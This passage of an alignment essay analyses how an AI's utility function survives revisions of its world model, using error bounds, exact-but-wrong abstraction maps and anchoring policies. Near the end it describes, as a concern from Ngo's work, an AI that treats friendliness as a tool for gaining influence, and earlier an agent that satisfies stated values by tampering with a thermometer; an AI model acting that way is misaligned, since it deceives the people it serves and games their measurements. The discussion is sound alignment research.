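Much smaller errors can reverse the ranking of two close options. If their values in A_n are 0.80 and 0.79, errors of just over 0.005 in opposite directions are enough. Choosing the worse option loses only 0.01, but an AI that makes the same choice a thousand times loses 10 points in total. Errors cannot reverse a ranking if the gap between the options is more than 2B·S. Zennaro and colleagues give the matching condition for the best option, that the error be at most half the gap between it and the next best.

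In the heated home, the human model assigns a value of 7 to switching the heating on and 2 to switching it off. With B = 12, this ranking is safe as long as S is below 5/24, or about 0.21. Warming the room by some other means has a value of 9, only 2 more than switching the heating on, so the ranking of those two options is safe only if S is below 2/24, or about 0.083. If each revision has an error of 0.01, the first ranking is safe for 20 revisions and the second for 8.

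### An error budget for many revisions

Suppose B is 1 and every revision has an error of 0.01. After 20 revisions, an expected utility can be off by at most 0.20, and choosing by A_0 can lose at most 0.40 in expected utility. The bound on this loss reaches 1 after 50 revisions, and the bound on the error reaches 1 after 100. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1 guarantees nothing. If the 0.01 is a Jensen–Shannon distance in bits, the bounds reach 1 after 43 and 85 revisions, respectively.

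Halving the error at each revision avoids this. The total error then stays below 0.02 however long the chain is, and the value lost through a wrong choice stays below 0.04. The table compares this with a constant error and with a slower decline, in which the k-th revision has an error of 0.01/k.

| Error of the k-th revision | Total after 20 | Total after 100 | Total after 1,000 | Error allowed at the 20th revision |
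|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.00 | no guarantee | 0.01 |
| 0.01/k | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01/2^(k−1) | under 0.02 | under 0.02 | under 0.02 | 0.00000002 |

With the slower decline in error, the total error has no upper limit in theory, but it grows so slowly that this hardly matters. The slower decline also requires far less accuracy from later revisions.

Later revisions might be more exact if the AI's models are converging on the truth, since two models that are both nearly right must nearly agree. They might also concern details that average out at the human level, such as splitting each heating zone into smaller ones. But statistical errors usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so halving them takes four times as much. If each revision halved the error, the tenth would need about 260,000 times as much data as the first. Verification would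 also get harder as mistakes became rarer. Méloux and colleagues show that the number of random tests needed to find a mistake is proportional to 1/p, where p is the fraction of cases it affects. And a replacement, such as the move from caloric to kinetic theory, could come late in the chain and change many predictions at once.

Errors can also appear to shrink when they haven't. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who chooses actions using a simulator fitted to old data while the real system slowly changes. In the paper's example, a shop that sells out doesn't learn whether customers would have bought more. Refitting the simulator to such data can't correct its predictions about larger orders. If an untried action steadily becomes the better one, the loss per period keeps rising, so the operator's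 total loss grows with the square of the running time. An AI that revises its model using only the results of its usual actions could have the same problem.

### When errors add up and when they cancel

The total error can reach the additive limit. Suppose U is 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one, and A_0 predicts that an action makes the room warm with probability 0.90. If each revision lowers that probability by 0.01, it is 0.70 after 20 revisions, and the expected utility has fallen by the full 0.20. This could happen if each new model adds a way for heat to escape that earlier models left out.

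If each revision is equally likely to raise or lower the probability by 0.01, independently of the others, many of the errors cancel. The standard deviation of the total error after n revisions is 0.01 × √n, which is 0.045 for 20 revisions and 0.10 for 100.

Choosing among many options undoes some of this benefit, because the option that looks best is often one whose errors happened not to cancel. If a hundred options are equally good and each has its own random errors, the one that looks best after 20 revisions will seem about 0.11 better than it is.

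### Plans with many steps

The bounds so far apply to predictions of the whole outcome of an action. If people check only each link's one-step predictions, the error can grow over a long plan. Lobel and Parr study this for a discounted total of rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the total is at most 100.

The usual proof adds a new error at every step and soon counts more than the entire probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two models' probability still overlaps. If the one-step predictions differ by at most δ in total variation, a fraction of at least 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step. With the same rewards in both models, the values differ by at most

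1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.01, the newer bound is about 50 out of 100, while the older one is 99. The paper also shows that no smaller bound is possible. For example, one model might predict that a warm home stays warm forever, while the other gives the boiler a 1% chance of failing permanently at each step. The home's value is 100 under the first model and about 50 under the second.

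The same argument applies between A_0 and A_n if the one-step error is at most δ from every fine state and the plan depends only on human-level states. After 20 revisions, each with a one-step error of 0.01, δ can be as large as 0.20, and the limit on the error in value is about 95 out of 100. Using the human model for long plans therefore requires either much smaller one-step errors or testing the links on whole plans.

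Tracking overlap doesn't improve the limit for the chain of revisions itself, because each revision can shift a full 0.01 of the probability, as in the cooling room example, rather than only 1% of the remaining overlap.

### Unbounded utilities

If utilities have no upper or lower limit, B is infinite and the bound does not limit the error in value. In the pipe example, the probability of a burst is 1 in 100 under A_2 and practically zero under A_0, so the total variation is only 0.01. A_0's estimate of the action's value is too high by 0.1 points if a burst lowers utility by 10 points, but by 1,000 points if a burst lowers it by 100,000.

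Capping the utility would restore the bound, but the AI would then be indifferent between a disaster at the cap and a far worse one. Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which Zennaro and colleagues use because it limits the difference between two averages. If U changes by at most m points per unit of distance between states, the error in expected utility is at most m times the Wasserstein distance, even if U is unbounded. However, as noted earlier, maps can stretch this distance.

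### Average errors and the agent's choice

The limit of 2B·S also fails if the ε_k are averages over interventions. Suppose an AI has 1,000 options. A_0 predicts 999 of them perfectly, and the best of these is worth 0.9. Under A_0 the last option is worth 1, but under A_n it is worth 0. The average error is 0.001, so the formula would limit the loss to 0.002. But an AI that chooses by A_0 will always pick the last option and lose 0.9. Using the largest error, which is 1, correctly gives no guarantee.

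The direction of the error matters. If A_0 had valued the last option at 0 when it was worth 0.5, the error would have been harmless, because the AI would have chosen the option worth 0.9 either way. Searching for the best option tends to select options whose value has been overestimated.

Beckers and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that an abstraction is often meant to leave out rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F isn't thinking of superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a heater with a fan is unlikely to do that. This defense is reasonable when a known mechanism carries out the intervention, but less so when an AI controls every heat source itself and may choose the strange arrangement because a model overestimates its value.

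Random testing is a slow way to find such an option, because people would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of testing the one bad option in 1,000. It is quicker to take the option that looks best in A_0 and recalculate its value in A_n before acting on it. In the example, the first check shows that the top option is worth 0, and the second confirms that the next one is worth 0.9. If the chosen option passes the check, the third bracket in the derivation is zero and the possible loss falls from 2B·S to B·S, where S is the sum of the largest errors. A_0 may still have underrated a better option, which checking only the top option can't reveal.

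## How values can shift even when every map is exact

An exact map gets every prediction right, but it may still be the wrong map, because the consistency equation compares only probabilities and can't distinguish two things that behave the same way. If people value one of them more than the other, a chain of maps with no abstraction error can attach the value to the wrong one.

### Two exact maps between the same models

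Suppose Alice and Bob live in identical flats. The human model A_0 has four variables: Alice's heater, Bob's heater, Alice's comfort and Bob's comfort. Each person is comfortable with probability 0.9 if their own heater is on and 0.2 if it is off. The AI's model A_1 has the same equations but numbers the flats 1 and 2. Flat 1 is Alice's, although nothing in the equations records this. With h for a heater and c for a resident's comfort, consider two maps from A_1 to A_0:

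τ_same(h_1, h_2, c_1, c_2) = (h_1, h_2, c_1, c_2)

τ_swap(h_1, h_2, c_1, c_2) = (h_2, h_1, c_2, c_1)

Both maps are exact. If someone switches heater 1 on and heater 2 off, A_1 predicts comfort with probability 0.9 in flat 1 and 0.2 in flat 2. The swap translates this prediction to 0.2 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob. It also translates the action to "Bob's heater on, Alice's off", for which A_0 predicts the same probabilities.

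Now let U be 1 if Alice is comfortable and 0 if she isn't. The two maps turn U into different utility functions on A_1.

| Action in A_1 | Expected utility with τ_same | Expected utility with τ_swap |
|---|---|---|
| Only heater 1 on | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Only heater 2 on | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Both on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both off | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An AI that uses the swap cares only about Bob. The error bounds can't reveal this, because the swap has zero error whichever distance is used. Stricter definitions don't rule out the swap either, since it gives each coarse variable its own fine variable and so is a strong and constructive abstraction. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, exactness ensures that two models agree about corresponding interventions, but it doesn't determine where the fine model represents each coarse variable.

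An exact map can also reverse a preference, which can be worse than helping the wrong person. Suppose a model records heating and temperature as deviations from normal, and temperature equals heating plus noise that is symmetric around zero. A map that reverses the signs of both variables is exact, but it turns a preference for warmth into a preference for cold.

Real flats are never quite identical, but a small difference does little to prevent a swap. If Bob's heater makes him comfortable with probability 0.89 instead of 0.9, the swap has an error of 0.01, so both maps pass a check that tolerates errors of that size. Telling which flat is which from the frequencies alone would take about 5,000 trials in each flat for a 95% chance of being right.

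### When the transferred utility is unique

The transferred utility is unique only if every exact map gives the same one. If τ is exact, this means

U∘τ = U∘τ′ for every other exact map τ′ from A_n to A_0.

Symmetries are one source of alternative maps. A symmetry σ of A_0 is a one-to-one exact map from A_0 to itself, such as the swap of Alice and Bob. Since exact maps compose, σ∘τ is exact whenever τ is. For both maps to give the same utilities, U must satisfy U∘σ = U on every state that τ reaches. The number of comfortable residents meets this condition, but a utility that counts Alice's comfort twice and Bob's once does not.

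People might accept a different utility function if it ranked all actions the same way, as U would if we multiplied it by a positive number or added a constant. This doesn't help with the swap, because swapping twice changes nothing, so the multiplier has to be 1 and the constant 0.

Alternatives also arise because a map discards detail, and there may be several ways to do that without error. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) tested methods that learn linear maps from 12 variables to 6, 4 or 2. All the methods found maps that closely matched the coarse distribution. But with only two coarse variables, the learned maps were further from the true ones, because more maps fitted the data. At best, the methods recovered the true map only up to sign.

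Low error can still be informative when the models have little symmetry. In another test, D'Acunto and colleagues generated a six-variable model and a two-variable abstraction of it, then tried every way of grouping the six variables. Only the true grouping brought the discrepancy below 0.0001.

### Loops and paths

In a chain, someone has to choose among the exact maps at every link. Suppose the AI replaces A_1 with A_2 and later returns to its old model, now called A_3. If τ_2 keeps the flats in order and τ_3 swaps them, the composite τ_2∘τ_3 maps the old model to itself with the flats swapped. The AI's beliefs are the same as before, but it now cares about Bob instead of Alice. De Blanc's round trips gradually weakened the agent's preferences, whereas this one keeps them at full strength but applies them to the wrong person.

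A second swap would undo the first, so only an odd number of swaps does harm. If each link independently has a probability p of swapping the flats, the probability that the whole chain swaps them is

(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2.

For p = 0.01, this is about 17% after 20 revisions and 43% after 100. In the long run it approaches 50%, and at 50% the chain carries no information about which resident is Alice.

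The same problem can appear without a return to an old model. Two research teams might revise A_1 in different ways and later arrive at the same A_4. If one team's chain preserves the order of the flats and the other's swaps it, the pulled-back utility on A_4 is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on which chain people follow. Comparing the two composites reveals the conflict but doesn't show which chain is wrong. If both chains contain a swap, the composites will agree, and comparing them won't reveal it.

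### Networks of causal abstractions

D'Acunto and colleagues use sheaves to study networks of causal models. A sheaf on a network assigns a collection of possible data to each node and each link, together with rules for translating a node's data onto its links. Two neighbours agree if their data match after translation. A global section is a choice of data for every node such that all neighbours agree. In these networks, each node is a causal model, and its data are a probability distribution over the model's variables.

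Abstraction maps a finer model to a coarser one, and embedding maps the coarser model back into the finer one. D'Acunto and colleagues call a network consistent if embedding a coarse model in a finer one and then abstracting always returns the original coarse model. They prove that a connected network is consistent exactly when each link passes this test separately.

For a loop that goes out along one path and back along another, the proof requires both paths to have the same composite map. They do because D'Acunto and colleagues set up the network with at most one arrow from any model to any other. The lemma cited in the proof shows only that each composite is a valid abstraction, and two valid abstractions can differ.

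Without that assumption, checking each link separately is not enough. Suppose the finest model has two thermometer readings for each flat. One intermediate model merges Alice's two readings, another merges Bob's, and the coarsest model has one temperature per person. Abstraction averages the readings, and embedding copies the average back to both thermometers. Every link keeps the flats in order except the one between the second intermediate model and the coarsest, which swaps them. Each link passes when checked separately. But if the coarsest model has Alice's flat at 22 degrees and Bob's at 15, embedding those values through the first intermediate model and abstracting through the second returns 15 for Alice and 22 for Bob.

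This network still has a global section if the two temperatures are independent and have the same distribution, because swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The probabilities can therefore be consistent across all the models even when different paths between two models match the temperatures differently.

Agreement can also remove detail. In one simulation by D'Acunto and colleagues, three models with three, two and two variables repeatedly mixed their own distributions with translations of their neighbours'. After 100 steps they had reached a global section, but each model's distribution had shrunk onto a single line. Any value that depended on variation in another direction would no longer have referred to anything in the model's distribution.

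Their financial application used five simulated trading agents that invest in US industries, some of which divide the industries more finely than others. They fitted the coarsest agent's model to real returns from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and generated the other agents' beliefs from it using known maps, so a global section had to exist. The learning procedure then received only the agents' beliefs and a list of which narrow industries belong to which broad ones. It recovered every link in the network, though the weights within each group were slightly off.

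Those small deviations changed what the agents bought. With the true maps, one agent split 35% of its money equally among three industries in one group and 65% equally among three in another. With the learned maps, it put nearly the same shares into a single industry from each group. D'Acunto and colleagues consider the two portfolios similar in substance, but say they might perform differently in real markets. In the coarse model, the industries in a group are equally good, so a tiny error in the map was enough to determine which one the agent bought.

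The list of industries also fixed what the coarse variables referred to before any learning began, because it came from the way the data provider had built the broad portfolios. An AI's new variables may come without such a list.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

The problem becomes more severe when people let a learning algorithm search a large class of maps for one with low error. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study this for neural networks. They look for an invertible function, called an alignment map, that rearranges the activations in each layer so that separate groups of the new coordinates represent the variables of a chosen algorithm. They prove that an alignment map with perfect accuracy exists for any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

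- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some setting that produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Like interchange abstraction, the theorem covers only interventions with values that arise from actual inputs. It also fixes the translation of the inputs and outputs in advance, but everything between them can vary.

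The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model must complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm's single inner variable records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. With non-linear alignment maps, randomly initialised models of every size matched the algorithm after 100% of the interventions. On a simpler task, which asks whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched, a small randomly initialised network reached over 80%.

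Not every attempt succeeded. For the simpler task, one algorithm that copies the first item into an inner variable stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't flexible enough.

One reply, made in the same paper as the theorem, is that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting. A perfect map exists, but nothing guarantees that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In the paper's experiments, maps trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another. Testing on new cases can therefore rule out many spurious maps.

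Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the language-model experiment, the accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's ability, as one would expect if the maps reflected something real in the model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear representations is stronger, and found linear maps that sometimes outperformed the network itself. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), even rotations can fit spurious features, for example by using a neuron that plays no causal role in the model.

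If the class of maps is broad enough to fit anything, low error is no evidence that a map captures what people value. Narrowing the class and testing on new cases both help, but neither would exclude the swap of Alice and Bob. The swap is linear, and it is exact on every state the AI will ever encounter. It is also no more complicated than the correct map, since renumbering the flats would turn each map into the other.

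### Tying variables to measurements and interventions

The main remedy is to give the variables a meaning outside the equations. Rischel and Weichwald informally define an implemented model as a causal model together with a procedure for measuring each variable and a physical way to perform each intervention. A map from a fine implemented model to a coarse one preserves the implementation if it meets two conditions, which the earlier bound on a model's distance from reality also relied on. A coarse intervention must have the same effect as a fine one drawn from the intervention kernel, and measuring a coarse variable must give the same result as measuring the corresponding fine variables and applying the map.

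Suppose people measure Alice's comfort in A_0 by asking her, while the AI measures c_1 with a reliable sensor in flat 1 and c_2 with one in flat 2. Under τ_same, Alice's answer should match the sensor in flat 1, and it does. Under τ_swap, it should match the sensor in flat 2, but the two disagree whenever only one resident is comfortable. With heater 1 on and heater 2 off, this happens on 74% of days, so three days of measurements would expose the swap with about 98% probability. τ_swap also fails the first condition, because switching on heater 2 doesn't affect Alice in the same way as switching on her own heater.

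Three days are enough because the comparison uses both models' measurements of the same flats on the same day. Frequencies from each model separately couldn't have distinguished the maps. D'Acunto and colleagues' method needs neither interventions nor joint measurements of this kind. They present this as an advantage, but it means the method has to rely on prior knowledge of which variables belong together.

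The test works only if people fix the procedures for A_0 independently of the map. Rischel and Weichwald expect that, given an implementation of the fine model, any map determines exactly one implementation of the coarse model that meets both conditions. If A_0 inherited its procedures through τ_swap, "Alice's comfort" would mean the reading in flat 2. The swap would then pass the test, and A_0 would match reality perfectly in the recognition game described earlier, although its predictions about "Alice's comfort" would be true of Bob rather than Alice.

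For a long chain, people can apply the test to the composite map. They read the sensors that A_n uses, translate the readings to A_0 and compare the result with Alice's answer. This catches an odd number of swaps without anyone having to find the faulty link.

A measurement procedure may itself capture the wrong thing. Rischel and Weichwald point out that setting a thermometer reading to t could mean holding a lighter next to the thermometer or taping its needle in place. If "warm room" means only that the needle is above 18, taping it there satisfies people's stated values. Ring and Orseau identified the same danger in agents that value their own observations. Using several independent procedures, such as reading a second thermometer and asking the resident, makes it harder but not impossible to satisfy the definition without warming the room.

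### Values about things no one can measure

People also care about things they can't measure directly, but measurements of other variables in the model may still identify those things. Once people have fixed the measured variables, the transferred utility only has to be the same under the exact maps that preserve those measurements. If Alice's private contentment depends on the warmth of her own flat, an exact map can't swap her contentment with Bob's while leaving the temperatures in place, because the predictions would then be wrong.

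The difficulty remains when two hidden variables have the same relations to everything measurable. Suppose a cold room causes Alice pain with probability 0.3 and, independently, fear with probability 0.3, and she groans if she has either. Nobody can measure pain or fear separately. A map that swaps them is exact and changes no measurement, so a utility that counts pain but not fear has two equally good translations, one that counts pain and one that counts fear.

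A physical intervention could distinguish pain from fear. Suppose people define "remove the pain" as giving pill P, but the AI's map translates it to giving pill Q, which removes fear. Either pill alone lowers the chance of a groan from 51% to 30%, so testing each one separately can't tell them apart. But if both pills did the same thing, adding Q after P would make no difference. Adding Q actually lowers the chance from 30% to zero, so the map is wrong.

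If people can't measure or act on two things separately, they can't find out by experiment which one a new variable represents. A utility that treats both alike still carries over to the new model. For any other utility, the AI could average over the remaining exact maps, which would give pain and fear equal weight, or it could look for actions that do well under all of them. If the two flats had been indistinguishable in this way, heating both would have given Alice a 0.9 chance of comfort under either map. With power for only one heater, no choice could have guaranteed her more than a 0.2 chance.

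## Whether to anchor values to the first model or the latest one

Any translation in the chain can be wrong, so people need a reference to check it against. They could always use the original human model, A_0, and the utility function U defined on it. Or they could treat the latest translation as the new statement of their values and discard the old one. The choice determines which mistakes they can still find later and what happens when they change their minds.

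### Four policies

Under policy (a), the AI composes the whole chain of maps. It keeps A_0, U and every map, and scores states of A_n with the pulled-back utility. People have to verify only the new map at each revision.

Policy (b) fits a new map from A_n to A_0 at each revision and ignores the models in between. Hibbard's model-based utility functions are similar, but use written descriptions in place of A_0. As its history grows and its model improves, the agent matches the descriptions to the new model and derives the utility function again.

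Policy (c) rewrites the utility function in terms of the new model and discards the old one. If the rewriting is exact, the result is U_n, the same function that (a) computes, so the two policies lead to the same choices at first and differ only in what people can check or repair afterwards. Hibbard showed, under some common assumptions, that an agent that could modify its utility function would choose not to. That result offers little protection against a bad rewriting, because an agent that trusts its translation has no reason to regard the rewriting as a modification.

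Policy (d) keeps the chain and checks it from time to time against a direct map.

| Policy | What it stores | What people verify at each revision | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Compose the chain | A_0, U, all the maps and all the models in between | The new link | A mistake in one link affects every later model |
| (b) Fit a new direct map | A_0, U and ways of measuring A_0's variables | The whole map from A_n to A_0 | Several maps may fit, and each revision may pick a different one |
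| (c) Rewrite and discard | A_n and U_n | The new link, before deleting the old model | Nobody can trace or undo a mistake |
| (d) Chain with checks | Everything in (a) and (b) | The new link, and sometimes the whole chain | Mistakes last until the next check, and the check may share them |

### The policies in the heated home

Suppose the AI's models leave out the resident, so the maps must compute her comfort from the temperature. People ask her, learn that she is comfortable at 18 degrees or above, and build this threshold into τ_1. A_2 is again the three-zone model and A_3 the minute-by-minute one.

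Each of these two models represents the home as 1 degree warmer than the previous model does. A home that is really at 18 degrees averages 19 in A_2 and settles at 20 in A_3. The maps τ_2 and τ_3 don't correct for this, but people accept any link that is within 1 degree, so both pass. The AI can use a stove to hold the home at any temperature, and it burns no more wood than its utility function requires. The table shows the home's actual temperature under each policy.

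| Policy | With A_1 | With A_2 | With A_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Compose the chain | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| (b) Direct map, fitted to A_0's predictions | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| (b) Direct map, fitted to the resident's answers | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| (c) Rewrite and discard | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| (d) Chain, with a check after the third revision | 18 | 17 | 16, then 18 |

Under (a), the AI keeps the home at what A_3 represents as 18 degrees, which is really 16. The resident is cold, and the two-degree error will carry over to every later model.

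Policy (b) has no such inheritance, but A_0 provides it with little information. The human model predicts only how often the room is warm with the heating on or off, and those predictions fit any threshold above 14 degrees and up to 20. A program that picks the midpoint holds the home at 17 after every revision, which is one degree too low each time. A less consistent program might choose 15 after one revision and 19 after the next. Asking the resident at several temperatures fixes the threshold at 18, but people have to repeat this for each new model.

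Policy (c) ends up at 16 degrees as well. Its utility function now gives 10 points for a temperature of 18 or more in A_3 and subtracts 2 for heating. The resident's complaint doesn't count as evidence of a mistake, because the function has no term for the resident.

With (d), people hold the home at various temperatures and ask her whether she is comfortable. She is comfortable from 20 degrees in A_3's terms, but the chain sets the threshold at 18. Comparing the stored models in pairs shows that τ_2 and τ_3 each introduced 1 degree of the error, and correcting those two maps repairs the chain for all later models too. The check has to include her answers, because if each later revision added another degree of error, a check against A_0's probabilities alone would find nothing wrong until the fifth model, when the threshold reached 14 degrees and an unheated home started to count as warm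 on cool days.

If each link may be off by 1 degree and the resident can tolerate an error of 2 degrees, people have to check at least every second revision. A check won't help if she says she is fine to avoid being a nuisance.

### The argument for anchoring

Three of the policies treat A_0 as the authority on what people value. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The original human model, together with U, expresses what people value.
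2. Each revision has a faithful map to the model before it.
3. Faithful maps preserve what people value.

It follows that the pulled-back utility expresses what people value, however many revisions there have been.

Whether the second and third premises hold depends on what "faithful" means. If a map only has to satisfy the consistency equation, the swap of Alice and Bob is faithful and the third premise is false. If a map must also connect each variable to the right thing in the world, the third premise is much more plausible, but comparing predictions isn't enough to establish the second. Replacements may also have no exact map. The first premise doesn't depend on the maps, but it has other problems.

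### Valuing the world rather than a model of it

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the fact that people value things they can't observe. Someone may want a missing friend to be living happily and never find out whether they are. Such things are latent variables, which a model infers from observations, and most of what people care about is latent.

People also want the things they value, not just the belief that they have them. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. They rank a world low if they notice mass graves in news photographs, but they miss the killings that no reporter covered. The AI could conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

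The pulled-back utility avoids this mistake because it scores what A_n predicts will happen, whether or not anyone would notice. But Wentworth sees a deeper problem. The AI needs its own model because the human model may predict badly, yet the latent variables that people's values refer to may be defined only in the human model. An abstraction map is a proposal for what those variables correspond to, and *The Pointers Problem* argues that nobody has a good account of what makes such a proposal correct.

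The heated home example shows why this matters for the first premise. In A_0, the resident is comfortable exactly when the room is warm. If she has a fever and shivers at 20 degrees, a map that infers comfort from temperature still gives the AI 10 points, as A_0 specifies. But people would surely respond that A_0 was wrong about comfort, not that they had valued warm rooms all along. They would judge the outcome by the resident's actual comfort, which A_0 was only their attempt to describe.

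A value also may not correspond to any single variable. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value isn't a single concept, plan or piece of brain matter. Someone who meets an old friend may briefly feel warmth, without either of them returning to the habits that made up the friendship. A model that assigns points to a "friendship" variable would leave most of this out.

### Concepts that refer to nothing

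Some human concepts may have no counterpart in a better model. Wei Dai, in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), describes a robot that collects loose change around a house. Its utility function takes everyday objects, such as coins and carpets, as inputs. When a prankster replaces the robot's world model with one based on particle physics, the function no longer receives those inputs, and the robot crashes.

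Wei Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Their everyday models treat the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic, and treat pain like a label on a person, which physics doesn't have. People keep the everyday model and use physics when they need a better prediction, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. He doubts that this will still work if minds can run on strange hardware, exist in huge numbers of copies or merge into groups. He adds that evolution put human world models together haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate them.

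Things that aren't fundamental are different from things that don't exist. Warmth isn't fundamental, but the word still refers to something in the world. Wentworth gives ghosts as an example of things that don't exist. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but an AI can't make them happy if there are none.

Searching for the map with the least error in the consistency equation favours finding a referent for a concept even when it has none. Suppose that in A_0, burning incense makes the household ghost content with probability 0.9, and nothing else does. The correct map sends every state of the AI's model to "no contented ghost", and its error is 0.9. Suppose also that incense, and nothing else, sets off the smoke alarm with probability 0.9. A map that sends "the alarm is sounding" to "the ghost is content" then has no error when someone burns incense. An AI that used this map to please the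 ghost would sound the alarm.

### Rescuing the utility function

One reply is that people should keep their values when they learn what the things they value consist of. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could decide that heat doesn't exist and despair, or they could decide that this motion is heat and go on valuing it. His default rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X.

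Yudkowsky presents this as a claim about what people should do, and admits that consistency alone doesn't support it. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is consistent, and so is one that values particle motion. He is instead addressing people who are still confused and would probably rather keep caring about something than about nothing.

The rule supports a chain of maps when there is one obvious Y. It helps less if people counted both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers as valuable warmth. The two are different things in physics, and people would have to decide whether both still matter.

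Yudkowsky's treatment of false theories is a greater challenge to the first premise. Suppose people had adopted the caloric theory and concluded that caloric fluid made warmth good. After the theory fails, they could look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky prefers to go back to how people felt about warmth before they adopted the theory, and to translate that feeling. He would do the same for someone who believed that goodness is whatever God commands and then came to think that there is no God. If A_0 already contains the false theory, then anchoring to A_0 means anchoring too late.

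Discarding every moral view with a factual mistake in its history might discard some of the best ones. Yudkowsky's example is opposition to slavery, which Christian theology helped to produce. He leaves open whether to keep explicit moral theories wherever they fit the new facts without much stretching, to distrust those that came from fragile reasoning, or to keep only the original intuitions.

### Natural latents

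Another reply is to look for concepts that a better model can't lose. *Natural Latents*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, considers two agents whose models agree about two observable things, X_1 and X_2, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable can have two useful properties:

- It mediates between X_1 and X_2 if the two are independent once its value is known.
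- It is redundant if either X_1 or X_2 alone is enough to determine it.

A natural latent has both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Measuring any moderately large portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give almost no information about the details of a distant one.

The main theorem is that if one agent's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that the other agent uses to fully explain the connection between X_1 and X_2. The other agent's latent must contain all the information that X_1 and X_2 share. The natural latent is redundant, so it is part of that shared information, and the other agent's latent therefore determines it.

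The converse also holds. The second agent could use either X_1 or X_2 as its latent, since each trivially mediates between them. A concept recoverable from both must be redundant. So among latents that mediate, only natural ones are guaranteed to be recoverable whichever mediating latent the other agent chooses.

If "warm" is a natural latent over two sets of measurements, any later model that makes the same predictions about those measurements and fully explains the connection between them must contain enough information to recover "warm", even if everything else in the model changes. This is useful to people who write down values before they know what the AI's later models will look like.

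The guarantee also runs directly from the latest model to the original concept, so it favours (b) and (d) over a chain without checks. In a worked example by Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second result leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. By the theorem, anyone who thinks in terms of the coin's bias can recover the first result to within about 0.12 bits. If each of 20 successive revisions offered only this guarantee about the model before it, the uncertainties could add up to 2.4 bits, more than the roughly 1 bit of information in the result. A direct guarantee stays at 0.12 bits after any number of revisions that meet the conditions.

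Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some feature is always the same in X_1 and X_2 and accounts for everything that connects them. Many everyday concepts may come close, since small children learn a new word from a handful of examples and so must already have a short list of things it could mean. But values may depend on concepts that don't come close. In the earlier example of pain and fear, a groan determines neither, so the theorem doesn't protect a utility that counts only pain.

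Even when a translation exists, somebody has to find it, because the theorem establishes only that the new model determines the old concept, not which function of the new model gives that concept.

### When a revision changes which values seem basic

The third premise is that faithful maps preserve what people value. Armstrong's idea of model splintering is that a concept may be well defined in the old model only because several features always occurred together there. In a new model, those features can occur separately, and the old values don't determine which of them mattered.

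His example is a factory in which every red object is also a smooth cube. An AI that learned to count the red objects there could, in a wider world, go on counting red objects, smooth objects or cubes, because all three rules pick out the same objects in the factory. In terms of causal abstraction, U fixes the utility of each new state only after somebody has decided which old state it belongs to, and a blue cube doesn't clearly belong to any old state.

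Armstrong shows that a chain can hide this. Suppose the AI first moves to the wider world while its model still records only colour, and then adds shape to the model. At each step, the only natural translation is to keep counting red objects. But in a direct translation from the factory model to the final one, "red" and "cube" are equally natural. Translating step by step therefore fixes the choice of "red" at the first step, without anyone noticing that there was a choice. He concludes that an AI should compare each new model with the one in which people originally stated the goal, as (b) and (d) do. Where the natural translations disagree, he would have the AI act cautiously or ask.

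A revision can also keep every old judgement but change the reason for it. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes agents that come to represent their old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians do this when they replace many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and keeping existing values and goals, which he calls conservatism.

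He worries about what happens to the old values afterwards. An AI that values emotional connections with people and wants to appear trustworthy might come to see both as ways of gaining influence. It could then stay friendly for only as long as friendliness was useful. Similarly, an AI that cares about Alice and Bob may sensibly work on the heating of their whole building. If the building's average temperature becomes the goal, the AI may let Alice's flat go cold to warm ten others.

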